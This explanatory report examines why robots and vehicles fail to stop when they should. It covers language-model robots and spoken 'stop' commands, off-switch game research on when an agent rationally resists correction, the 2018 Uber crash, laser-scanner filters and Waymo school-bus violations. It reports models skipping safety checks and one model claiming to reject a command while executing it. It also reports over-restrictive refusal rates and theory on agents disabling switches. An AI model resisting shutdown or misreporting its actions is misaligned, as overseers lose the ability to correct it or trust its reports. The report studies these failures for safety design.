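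These pooled figures are too pessimistic for a robot with an ordinary prompt, because six of the seven prompts urged caution. With the ordinary prompt, which included no defence, the models still halted on only 9.6% to 40.4% of all the phrases, depending on the model. Many of the phrases were hazard warnings, for which alerting someone might be a reasonable response, so not every failure to halt was a mistake. Without an inserted phrase, the models halted in fewer than 0.5% of trials, so they made few false stops but missed many stops, much like a recogniser with a high threshold.

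The models halted less often when the operator typed instructions and the audio log contained only overheard speech. They halted on 2.2% to 3.9% of phrases in that setup, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% when the operator's instructions also came as audio. Giving the operator a trusted channel seems to make a model give less weight to speech from anyone else. This helps a robot ignore a hoax, but it could also keep the robot from stopping when a visitor whose sleeve is caught calls out.

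Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen whose safety training other developers had removed by editing the model's weights. It halted in 14.5% of trials, about as often as the original (13.8%). At least in this model, halting seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions, which would help explain why a contrary instruction from the developer can override it.

These rates may not apply to a real robot. Steinberg and Gal inserted text directly into the log, so no speech recogniser had to process noisy audio. They simulated the choice of action but not physical movement, and tested only defences that a developer can write into a prompt. Larger models may also behave differently.

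### When ignoring a stop command is rational

A robot that hears well and aims to help can sometimes have a reason to ignore "stop", so ignoring it does not always mean the robot is broken or badly trained. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose only goal is to serve a person's interests, but which is uncertain what they are. When considering an action, the robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

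Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, and that switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4.

If it waits, and the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

Waiting is better because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational person, leaving the off switch working is never worse for the robot than its other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

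Now suppose the stop signal is wrong with probability *e*. It stops a good action with probability *e*, and with the same probability fails to stop a bad one. The value of obeying the signal becomes

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 1 + 0.2 × *e* × (−2) = 0.8 − 1.2*e*.

This is more than 0.4 only when *e* is below one third. If *e* is 0.4, a robot that receives a stop signal should still assign a 73% probability to its action being good. Its expected gain is 0.18 from carrying on and zero from stopping, so given its estimates, it is reasonable for the robot to ignore a command it has heard and understood.

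This is the rule from the first section in another form. A false stop loses a benefit of 1 and a missed stop causes a harm of 2, so the robot should stop when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 2), or one third. At *e* = 1/3, the probability of harm after a stop signal is exactly one third.

The prompt in Steinberg and Gal's experiment tells the model that its audio log often contains noise, hallucinations and false transcriptions. In the game, this corresponds to a large *e*. A model that believes the prompt and therefore discounts "stop" is reasoning correctly from what its developer told it.

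But "unreliable" can mean two different things. Let *f* be the probability that a stop signal arrives when the action is good, and *m* the probability that no signal arrives when it is bad. Obeying then beats ignoring if

0.8*f* + 0.4*m* < 0.4.

If *f* is only 1%, obeying is worthwhile even when *m* is 97%. A microphone that misses most commands is a poor safety device, but its misses are no reason to doubt the commands it does pick up. Only false commands justify that doubt, and a developer can measure how often they occur instead of telling the model to distrust all audio.

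The robot's confidence in its own plan matters just as much. If it believes that the action is good with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8, obeying pays only while *e* is below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to leave the switch working is

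Δ = σ² × *R* − |μ| × *P*.

*R* measures how strongly the person's willingness to let the robot proceed rises with the value of the action, and *P* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. When Δ is negative, the robot does better by deciding for itself.

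A robot is sometimes right to ignore a stop command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot with too little confidence in its judgement will be of little use. In their simulations, the robot lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

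### What the game leaves out

The robot's estimate of *e* may be wrong, and a distrustful prompt can make it too high. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a criticism by Carey, who showed that an agent with mistaken beliefs about a person's rationality or values can resist correction even within this framework. In the example, if the signal is wrong only 5% of the time but the robot believes the figure is 40%, it will ignore the signal. Ignoring it has an expected value of 0.4, whereas obeying would be worth 0.74.

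Later versions of the game are easier to relate to spoken commands. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) replaces the bell curve with the probability that the action is better than switching off and the probability that the person acts rationally, much as in the example here. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's choice as a message that the robot has to interpret, and allows for people not being fully rational.

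The robot and the person may also have different information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues showed that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist being switched off. A robot might detect that the arm's path is clear and treat a shout as a mistake. But when a robot arm is near someone's body, that person often has better information, because she can feel the arm pressing on her and the robot may have no sensor there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot can learn about its objective in some other way, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

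*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the result assumes a robot that already tries to maximise the person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. A language model given a system prompt and a list of household tasks is not guaranteed to do this. The game is still useful because it shows that even a robot trying to maximise the person's utility can ignore a stop command.

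One response is to design the robot so that it doesn't weigh a stop command against its task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares a shutdown command to an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the robot's task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utilities is enough to keep an agent correctable in a version of the game where the two players see different things. With either approach, the robot still has to recognise the command.

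A stop command also doesn't always call for the same action. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem in terms of shutdown requests in particular circumstances, because the right behaviour may differ between them. For example, a robot arm holding a patient's weight shouldn't simply go limp. The planner could help choose the safest way to stop, but that is a much narrower job than deciding whether to stop.

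### Models that skip their checks

Real language models don't calculate expected values as neatly as the robot in the game, and they may not even check the information that should make them stop. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) put language models in control of a humanoid robot and gave them five explicit safety rules. For instance, the robot had to stop if its camera disconnected or a person came within half a metre. Before every movement, the model had to check the camera, the distance to the nearest person and the battery.

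The main test ran five 100-turn sessions for each model and setting, using scripted commands and artificial sensor readings. Bajrami and colleagues counted a case of "sensor neglect" whenever a model skipped at least one of the three checks after a request to move. With the full conversation in view, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 9.0 cases a session and GPT-4o-mini 18.4. Once the battery ran low, Claude checked only the battery for up to 15 turns in a row, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for up to 12. The models were right to refuse movement at that point, so these lapses were not themselves dangerous, but a model that has stopped checking the distance sensor won't detect a person stepping in front of the robot.

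Shortening the conversation history helped some models and harmed another. Claude's sensor neglect fell to 0.2 cases a session. GPT-4o-mini's rose to 28.8, apparently because its history no longer included the early turns that had established the routine. Its rule violations also rose, from 19 to 36 over five sessions. Gemini had no violations with the full history and one with the shortened history. Violations by qwen3:8b, a small model running on a local computer, fell from 156 to 51.

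In one of the logged violations, a person stood 0.6 metres away and the operator asked the robot to move at 50% speed, above the 30% limit. GPT-4o-mini wrote that it had rejected the command, but moved the robot at 50% anyway. A developer who read only the replies would have thought the rule was working.

Stopping too often also caused trouble. In an early session, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its turn, which left the robot unable to respond to anything else. Bajrami and colleagues then capped calls at 20 a turn, and Gemini reached the cap on 21 turns in later sessions.

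These tests used sensor rules rather than spoken stop commands, but the delays would matter for a spoken command too. With the full history, the three cloud models' median times to handle a command ranged from 4.4 to 5.9 seconds. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel between 1.1 and 1.5 metres in that time. Even the local model took 1.3 seconds. Bajrami and colleagues recommend leaving rules with clear triggers to conventional software that runs independently of the language model, and the delays alone would justify this.

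More capable models don't fully solve the problem. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) measured how often models in robot-like tasks left out a necessary safety intervention and how often they imposed a needless restriction. In its single-snapshot tests, Claude Opus 5.5 left out 4.6% of interventions and GPT-6 Astra 6.5%, but they were needlessly restrictive in 49.2% and 41.7% of cases. The small Qwen3.5-4B was needlessly restrictive in only 1.9% but left out 64.7% of interventions. The large models were much safer by the first measure, but their frequent false alarms could tempt a developer to add a prompt that tells them to be less cautious.

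A stop command also has to be tested while the robot is moving, because what a model says it would do can differ from what it does. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that models refused 73% to 84% of hazardous requests in text, but only about 18% to 25% when they controlled a robot. On a physical robot, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the requests in 201 trials. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model declined all 15 hazardous instructions when asked about them before the first movement, but refused none of them while acting. Refusing a request is different from stopping, but a developer who asks a model in chat whether it would obey a shout of "stop" may get an equally misleading answer.

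### What a transcript leaves out

All of this assumes that the model receives the right words. *When Robots Mishear Us* tests what happens when it doesn't by adding simulated speech-recognition errors to instructions from two existing safety benchmarks, SafeAgentBench and POEX. Some of the errors led the models that control robots to accept and carry out harmful instructions. A transcription error can therefore create a dangerous command as well as hide a stop command. If "don't turn on the stove" loses its first word, the robot receives a clear instruction to turn it on.

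Even a perfect transcript leaves out the sound of the voice, so "Stop it" reads the same whether it is a joke between friends or a cry of pain. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 AI systems on decisions that the sound of a voice should change. When systems were given the audio instead of their own transcripts, they went ahead unsafely 12 percentage points less often and were no more prone to needless caution. But the four leading systems still went ahead unsafely 15 percentage points more often than human volunteers did.

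The transcript also loses most of the evidence about who is speaking, and to whom. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, had one model judge whether speech recorded through smart glasses was meant for it. The system acted on 7.9% of remarks meant for someone else when the model judged from the audio, and on 21.6% when it judged from a transcript. This loss of evidence helps to explain why a prompt about registered voices did so little for Steinberg and Gal's robot, which needed the missing information to follow the prompt.

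### A separate path for "stop"

Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend changing the robot's design instead of rewording its prompt. A speech recogniser could check the speaker's voice before passing on any text, and a hardware interlock or a small dedicated classifier could handle safety signals outside the language model. They didn't test these designs, and they leave open whether the designs would avoid the trade-off they found between resisting hoaxes and responding to real alarms.

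Latif and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that they might. Their system has a separate decision layer, which receives the language model's proposed action and evidence about the speaker, then chooses whether to act, wait, ask a question or stay silent. Without the layer, the model acted on 41.2% of remarks meant for someone else. The best of several prompts lowered this to 19.4%, and the layer lowered it to 7.9%. With the layer, the system still served 84.6% of valid requests, assuming that users answered its questions successfully, compared with 88.4% without it.

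A design that demands more certainty as the harm from a wrong action rises would be wrong for a stop command. In one example, it requires 85% certainty for an action that is easy to undo and 97% for one whose failure would be ten times as bad. It stays silent when the evidence is evenly balanced. This is sensible for "order more milk", but ignoring a real "stop" is worse than halting for noise, so the robot should halt by default. Asking "did you mean me?" would take time that the person may not have.

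Checking the speaker's identity raises a similar problem. A robot that accepts "stop" only from its registered owner would ignore a visitor, a child or a nurse, who may be the first to see that something is wrong. For most home and assistive robots, it seems better to let anyone stop the machine and to check identity only before it starts or resumes a task. Hoaxes would still be possible, but in a home they would mostly waste time. A warehouse with more to lose from repeated halts could give its staff authenticated radio buttons, alongside emergency stops that anyone can press.

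The local detector that Xiao and Cossovich built for their wheelchair-mounted arm handles "stop" without sending it to the language model. Some robots also use a second model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, and deleting that instruction may not stop the robot. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) found in simulation that such models can carry out a task even when the instruction is empty or nonsense. The stop signal should therefore go all the way to the motor controller and block movement commands, whatever either model outputs next.

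## Filters that wait before stopping: Uber's test car and factory laser scanners

For Uber's 2018 test car and for factory laser scanners, the signal to stop is a person in the way rather than a command. The sensors have to distinguish that person from a shadow, an insect or a cloud of dust, which is the same filtering problem as with a spoken "stop".

Uber's test car and factory laser scanners both use a persistence filter, which means they stop only if the signal lasts. Even the input from an emergency-stop button usually has a filter of a few milliseconds. Uber's car waited one second before it could brake hard. Some laser scanners can wait longer and still protect people, so the length of a delay alone doesn't determine whether it is safe.

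### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

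The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from the goal assigned to that label and the object's earlier positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the system ignored all positions recorded before the change.

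| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
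| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but none of these predictions had her crossing it. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the system treated her as stationary each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for the system to register movement, it assumed that she was travelling along the lane, like traffic. The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from measured speed and only while it kept labelling the object as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

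The reset acted as an unintended persistence filter, because an object's movement counted only once its label had stayed the same. But the sensors had tracked her position throughout, and a car can detect that something is crossing the road without identifying it.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far across for that to work, and the system detected an emergency for the first time, 4.4 seconds after it had first detected her.

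### One second without braking

Uber's system then began what the company called action suppression. In an emergency, it held back its braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. The system counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

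Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make extreme manoeuvres to avoid hazards that didn't exist. The concern was reasonable, because needless hard braking in traffic can cause a crash. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, though the NTSB doesn't say whether false alarms caused any of them.

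The car travelled nearly 19 metres during the one-second suppression. At 39 mph, the speed at which it hit Herzberg, it would have travelled about 17 metres, but it was going slightly faster when the suppression began.

According to the NTSB's timeline, the system alerted the operator only at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* incorrectly reported that the alert came at the start.

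The rule for what the car did after the wait was a bigger flaw than the wait itself. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. But the wait began because braking within the limits was already not enough to prevent a collision. After another second at almost full speed, it could be enough only if the obstacle had moved away or had never existed. If a real person stayed in the car's path, the car would therefore only sound the alert and slow gradually.

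### Could the car have stopped?

Braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have helped, but how much depends on how hard the car braked. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but slowly, and the extra time might have let her walk clear.

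Under Uber's own limits, the benefit would have been much smaller, because braking could build up only gradually and the car would still have been travelling at roughly 30 to 35 mph when it reached her. Removing the one-second wait would therefore have done little unless Uber had also allowed the system to brake more sharply and to brake for a crash it couldn't prevent.

Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had both. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supported the result. In those tests, the standard car either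 avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had disabled Volvo's system during automated driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but with Volvo's system off, only the operator could brake hard during the suppressed second.

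The operator was watching a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last such glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

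The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Action suppression doesn't appear in the statement of probable cause. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

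The operator's failure was also predictable. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely checked video from the operator-facing camera. A safety argument that depends on somebody taking over within a second needs evidence that people do so, which Uber could have collected with its cameras.

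Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them that December, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had shortened the suppression period in steps, testing the effect, and then removed it. The new software braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it, and let braking build up four times as fast. It kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, brought back a second operator, and used a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

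When Uber replayed the crash data through a later version of its software, the car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, that version contained other changes, so the replay can't isolate the effect of any one change. Braking that early would have prevented an emergency, which suggests that better prediction mattered most.

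Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay. This is weak evidence about the delay at 45 mph, because the new tests were slower and covered a single one-mile loop. Still, trying shorter delays on a closed course or on recorded data before the crash might have shown Uber how many false alarms the full second was preventing.

### A scanner that waits for the dust to clear

A safety laser scanner guards an area around a machine, such as the floor in front of a robot arm. It sweeps a laser beam in a flat fan and times the reflections to measure the distance to objects. An engineer marks out part of the fan as a protective field. When the scanner detects something there, it switches off its safety outputs and the machine makes a protective stop.

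Dust, insects and welding sparks also reflect the beam. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) describes a persistence filter called multiple sampling, which sets how many times the scanner must detect an object before it reacts. The setting ranges from two to 16 scans, and SICK recommends two in clean surroundings, four on moving vehicles and eight where there is dust. *NANS3-AAAZ30AN1* (2026), SICK's data sheet for another scanner, also lists the feature.

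With the scanner set to 40 milliseconds (ms) a scan and *n* scans required, the response time is

*t* = *n* × 40 ms + 10 ms.

Eight scans therefore take 330 ms, compared with 90 ms for two. The person keeps walking during the extra time, so the engineer has to make the protective field deeper.

The international standard for this calculation is ISO 13855, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). It requires that safeguards detect a person's approach "in time to achieve the intended risk reduction", which usually means before the person can reach a moving part. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula:

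*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*.

*S* is the separation distance between the edge of the field and the danger. *K* is the speed of approach, which is 1.6 metres a second for walking. *T* is the overall response time, including the scanner's response, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far someone could reach past the edge of the field before the scanner reacts, and *Z* allows for things like measurement error and worn brakes.

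Because *T* includes the scanner's response time, it includes the filter's delay. Every extra 40 ms scan adds

1.6 m/s × 0.04 s = 0.064 m,

or 64 mm, to the depth of the field.

Suppose that a fixed machine takes 0.3 seconds to stop and the scanner sits 30 centimetres above the floor. With the reach and measurement allowances in SICK's manual, which uses the formula from the previous edition of the standard, the distances are:

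| Scans required | Scanner response | Distance walked before the machine stops | Depth of field needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 ms | 0.62 m | 1.77 m |
| 4 | 170 ms | 0.75 m | 1.90 m |
| 8 | 330 ms | 1.01 m | 2.15 m |
| 16 | 650 ms | 1.52 m | 2.67 m |

The 2024 edition has new allowances, so an engineer would have to recalculate the last column, but each scan still adds 64 mm.

Other scanners can be much slower at the same setting. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series* lists 640 ms for 16 scans in high-speed mode and 1,280 ms in standard mode. The standard-mode delay is longer than Uber's one-second suppression, and a person could walk about two metres in that time. An engineer can still use the setting safely if there is room for two extra metres of clearance.

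More people will walk through a deeper field, so a filter that prevents stops from dust can cause more stops from passers-by. Cleaning the air or shielding the scanner from sparks may reduce both kinds of stop.

For a driverless cart, the 2024 standard also adds a term to the calculation for how far the cart travels before it stops. At 1.5 metres a second, the cart covers 60 mm during each extra scan while the person covers 64 mm, so each extra scan adds about 124 mm to the required distance.

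### When the calculation fails

The formula covers people who walk. ISO explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 metres a second covers 120 mm during each extra scan, but the formula adds only 64 mm to the field's depth. With the 16-scan setting in the example, a runner would cover 2.85 metres before the machine stopped, which is more than the whole depth of the field. With two scans, the field is 1.77 metres deep and the runner would cover 1.17 metres, leaving about 60 centimetres, less than an arm's length. A long filter therefore leaves less margin for behaviour that the formula doesn't cover.

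People can also get the field wrong. A technician tired of dust stopping the line might raise the setting from two scans to eight without redrawing the field. The field would then be 384 mm too shallow, and somebody walking in could reach the machine almost a quarter of a second before it stops. Nothing would look wrong in daily use, and there would be fewer false stops. SICK's manual marks this as a danger and tells the user to adjust the distance after any such change. A study published by DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, examined mistakes in setting the size of scanner fields. It emphasised that users must add the manufacturer's supplement for measurement error, because scanners are imprecise at the edges of objects.

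Uber's mistake was similar but larger. The car's software added a second to its response time without starting the response any earlier.

### Three detections in a row

Distance can make up for a delay, but a persistence filter can also miss a person altogether. Suppose that a sensor detects a real person in 80% of scans and mistakes noise for a person in 1%. If the scans are independent, the probability that three in a row all detect the person is

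0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51%. The probability that noise passes the same test is 0.01³, or one in a million. At 25 scans a second, noise would cause about 900 false detections an hour without a filter, nine an hour if the sensor needed two in a row, and one every 11 hours if it needed three. The appeal of the filter is obvious, as is the price.

A person who stays in view gets more than one chance. If *p* is the probability of detection in each scan, the average wait for the first run of *n* detections is

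(1 − *pⁿ*) / ((1 − *p*) × *pⁿ*) scans.

At 80%, a run of three takes 4.8 scans on average. A run of eight takes 25 scans, or one second instead of the expected 0.32. A run of 16 takes 173 scans, or nearly seven seconds, which is long enough to use up any reasonable safety distance. At 99%, a run of eight takes only 8.4 scans.

The safety-distance formula therefore works only if the sensor detects a person in practically every scan. Laser scanners come close to this under specified conditions. SICK specifies the smallest object its scanner reliably detects at each setting, and the scanner can detect surfaces that reflect as little as 1.8% of the light. A speech recogniser in a noisy room has no such guarantee, and neither did Uber's object classifier, so counting 40 ms per scan for either would badly underestimate the delay.

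Real scans aren't independent of each other. A drifting cloud of dust can fill the field for several scans, so noise passes the filter more often than one time in a million. Misses also come in runs. In the extreme case, the sensor detects 80% of people in every scan and the other 20%, perhaps because of dark clothing, in none. The chance of detecting a person in three scans in a row then rises from 51% to 80%, but the machine never stops for the people it misses.

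A filter can miss a signal that ends too soon. When a scanner's beam forms an upright curtain across a doorway, a person walks through it instead of along the field. Someone 30 centimetres deep, from chest to back, crosses it in 0.19 seconds at walking speed, which is four or five scans. A filter that needs eight would not react. SICK permits only two scans for this arrangement and warns that a person could otherwise pass through undetected. A filter can miss a short, shouted "stop" for the same reason.

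A filter can also count detections that aren't consecutive. If the sensor in the example needs detections in any two of three scans, it detects the person 90% of the time and passes noise 0.03% of the time. Both figures are better than those for a single scan, because a miss no longer erases the detections before and after it. Uber's original software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time it changed her label, whereas the later software kept them and could combine imperfect observations.

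### Where the person is during the wait

Uber could have kept a one-second check if it had started the check earlier. At 45 mph, the highest speed in the Tempe tests, a car needs about 29 metres to stop at the permitted 7 metres per second squared, even if it reaches that deceleration immediately. Waiting a second adds 20 metres, so the system would have had to start checking a suspected hazard at least 49 metres away, or about 2.4 seconds before reaching it. The car first detected Herzberg at more than twice that distance, but the system started the check only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision.

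The scanner's delay passes while the person is still crossing a strip of floor that the engineer added to allow for it. The machine can safely run at full speed during the delay because nobody walking can reach it yet. When the count is complete, the scanner switches off its outputs, whether or not stopping will prevent every injury. It also switches them off if it detects an internal fault or if its window gets too dirty.

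A machine that doesn't have enough distance to wait can still warn people or slow down while it checks. Uber's car could have alerted the operator and started to brake moderately. At 3 metres per second squared, one second of braking takes off about 7 mph, and braking this gently for a false alarm is much less likely to cause a crash than an emergency stop. Laser scanners offer a similar option. An engineer can set up a warning field, a larger zone outside the protective field, to sound a signal or slow the machine before a full stop is necessary.

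The same reasoning applies to a spoken "stop". The drone recogniser described earlier waits a tenth of a second for another high score. A robot arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel 2.5 centimetres in that time, which a designer could add to the clearance around the user. When the arm is already touching someone, there is no clearance to increase, so it should start slowing at the first plausible "stop" and confirm the command afterwards.

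## Waymo robotaxis that stopped for school buses and then drove on

In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them while the buses' stop arms were still out. Waymo's cars moved off while the stop command was still in force, whereas Uber's filter had delayed the start of a stop.

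An American school bus flashes red lights and extends one or more stop signs while children get on or off. Drivers in Texas must stop and wait until the bus moves again, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops, checks that the way is clear and goes. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, complains in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Waymo's cars treat a bus like a stop sign.

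### One rule overrides another

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side past the extended stop arm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, describing what happened in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been similar incidents.

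The Austin school district, Austin ISD, had cameras on all 519 of its buses. None of the drivers had reported a Waymo, but the Atlanta case prompted the district to review its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November, the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road.

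Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a conflict between two rules. One rule kept a car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The other required the car not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The second rule had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The new software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

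In these incidents, the car recognised the stop arm and began to yield, but then drove on because a prediction about traffic outweighed the stop command. A language model can similarly give little weight to a "stop" that it has transcribed correctly. A better camera or a lower threshold for recognising buses would not have prevented these incidents.

Waymo's engineers found the conflict in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

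That fault probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, so at least seven of the 19 violations in Austin were not among them. Some of those may not have led to a citation that Waymo knew about. But NewsNation's account of the bus videos describes cars that drove past a bus's first stop arm and halted abruptly before the second, and others that never stopped. A car that brakes halfway along a bus has recognised or reacted to the command late, which is a different failure from moving off too soon.

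### Violations after the fix

Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that software updates were in place. The updates began to reach the cars that day, and the last ones arrived 12 days later. The district's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five violations had happened since the letter. Waymo refused their demand to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law.

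Some of those five cars may still have been running the old software, but that can't explain the later violations. The district reported a 20th citation as of 1 December. Early that month it lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the total was 24.

The violations seem to have become less frequent, but they continued. The district counted five more in the eight weeks after its letter, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. Those eight weeks included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the numbers are so small.

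On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA states in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential.

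NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix shows that the problem continued, but without the counts, outsiders can't tell how much the fix helped. The fault was active for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could have come after the fix even if it prevented many others. For example, if there were ten incidents a month at first and the fix prevented three-quarters of them, there would be 20 incidents before the fix and about 22 in the nine or so school months after it.

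NHTSA's list also can't simply match the Austin district's. By 18 November the district knew of 16 of the 24 violations it had counted by mid-January, so NHTSA must have included many incidents from later months or other places, or left out many of the early ones. Published counts for Atlanta disagree too. The Reuters report in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives six violations, but Education Week (2026) had already reported nine in January.

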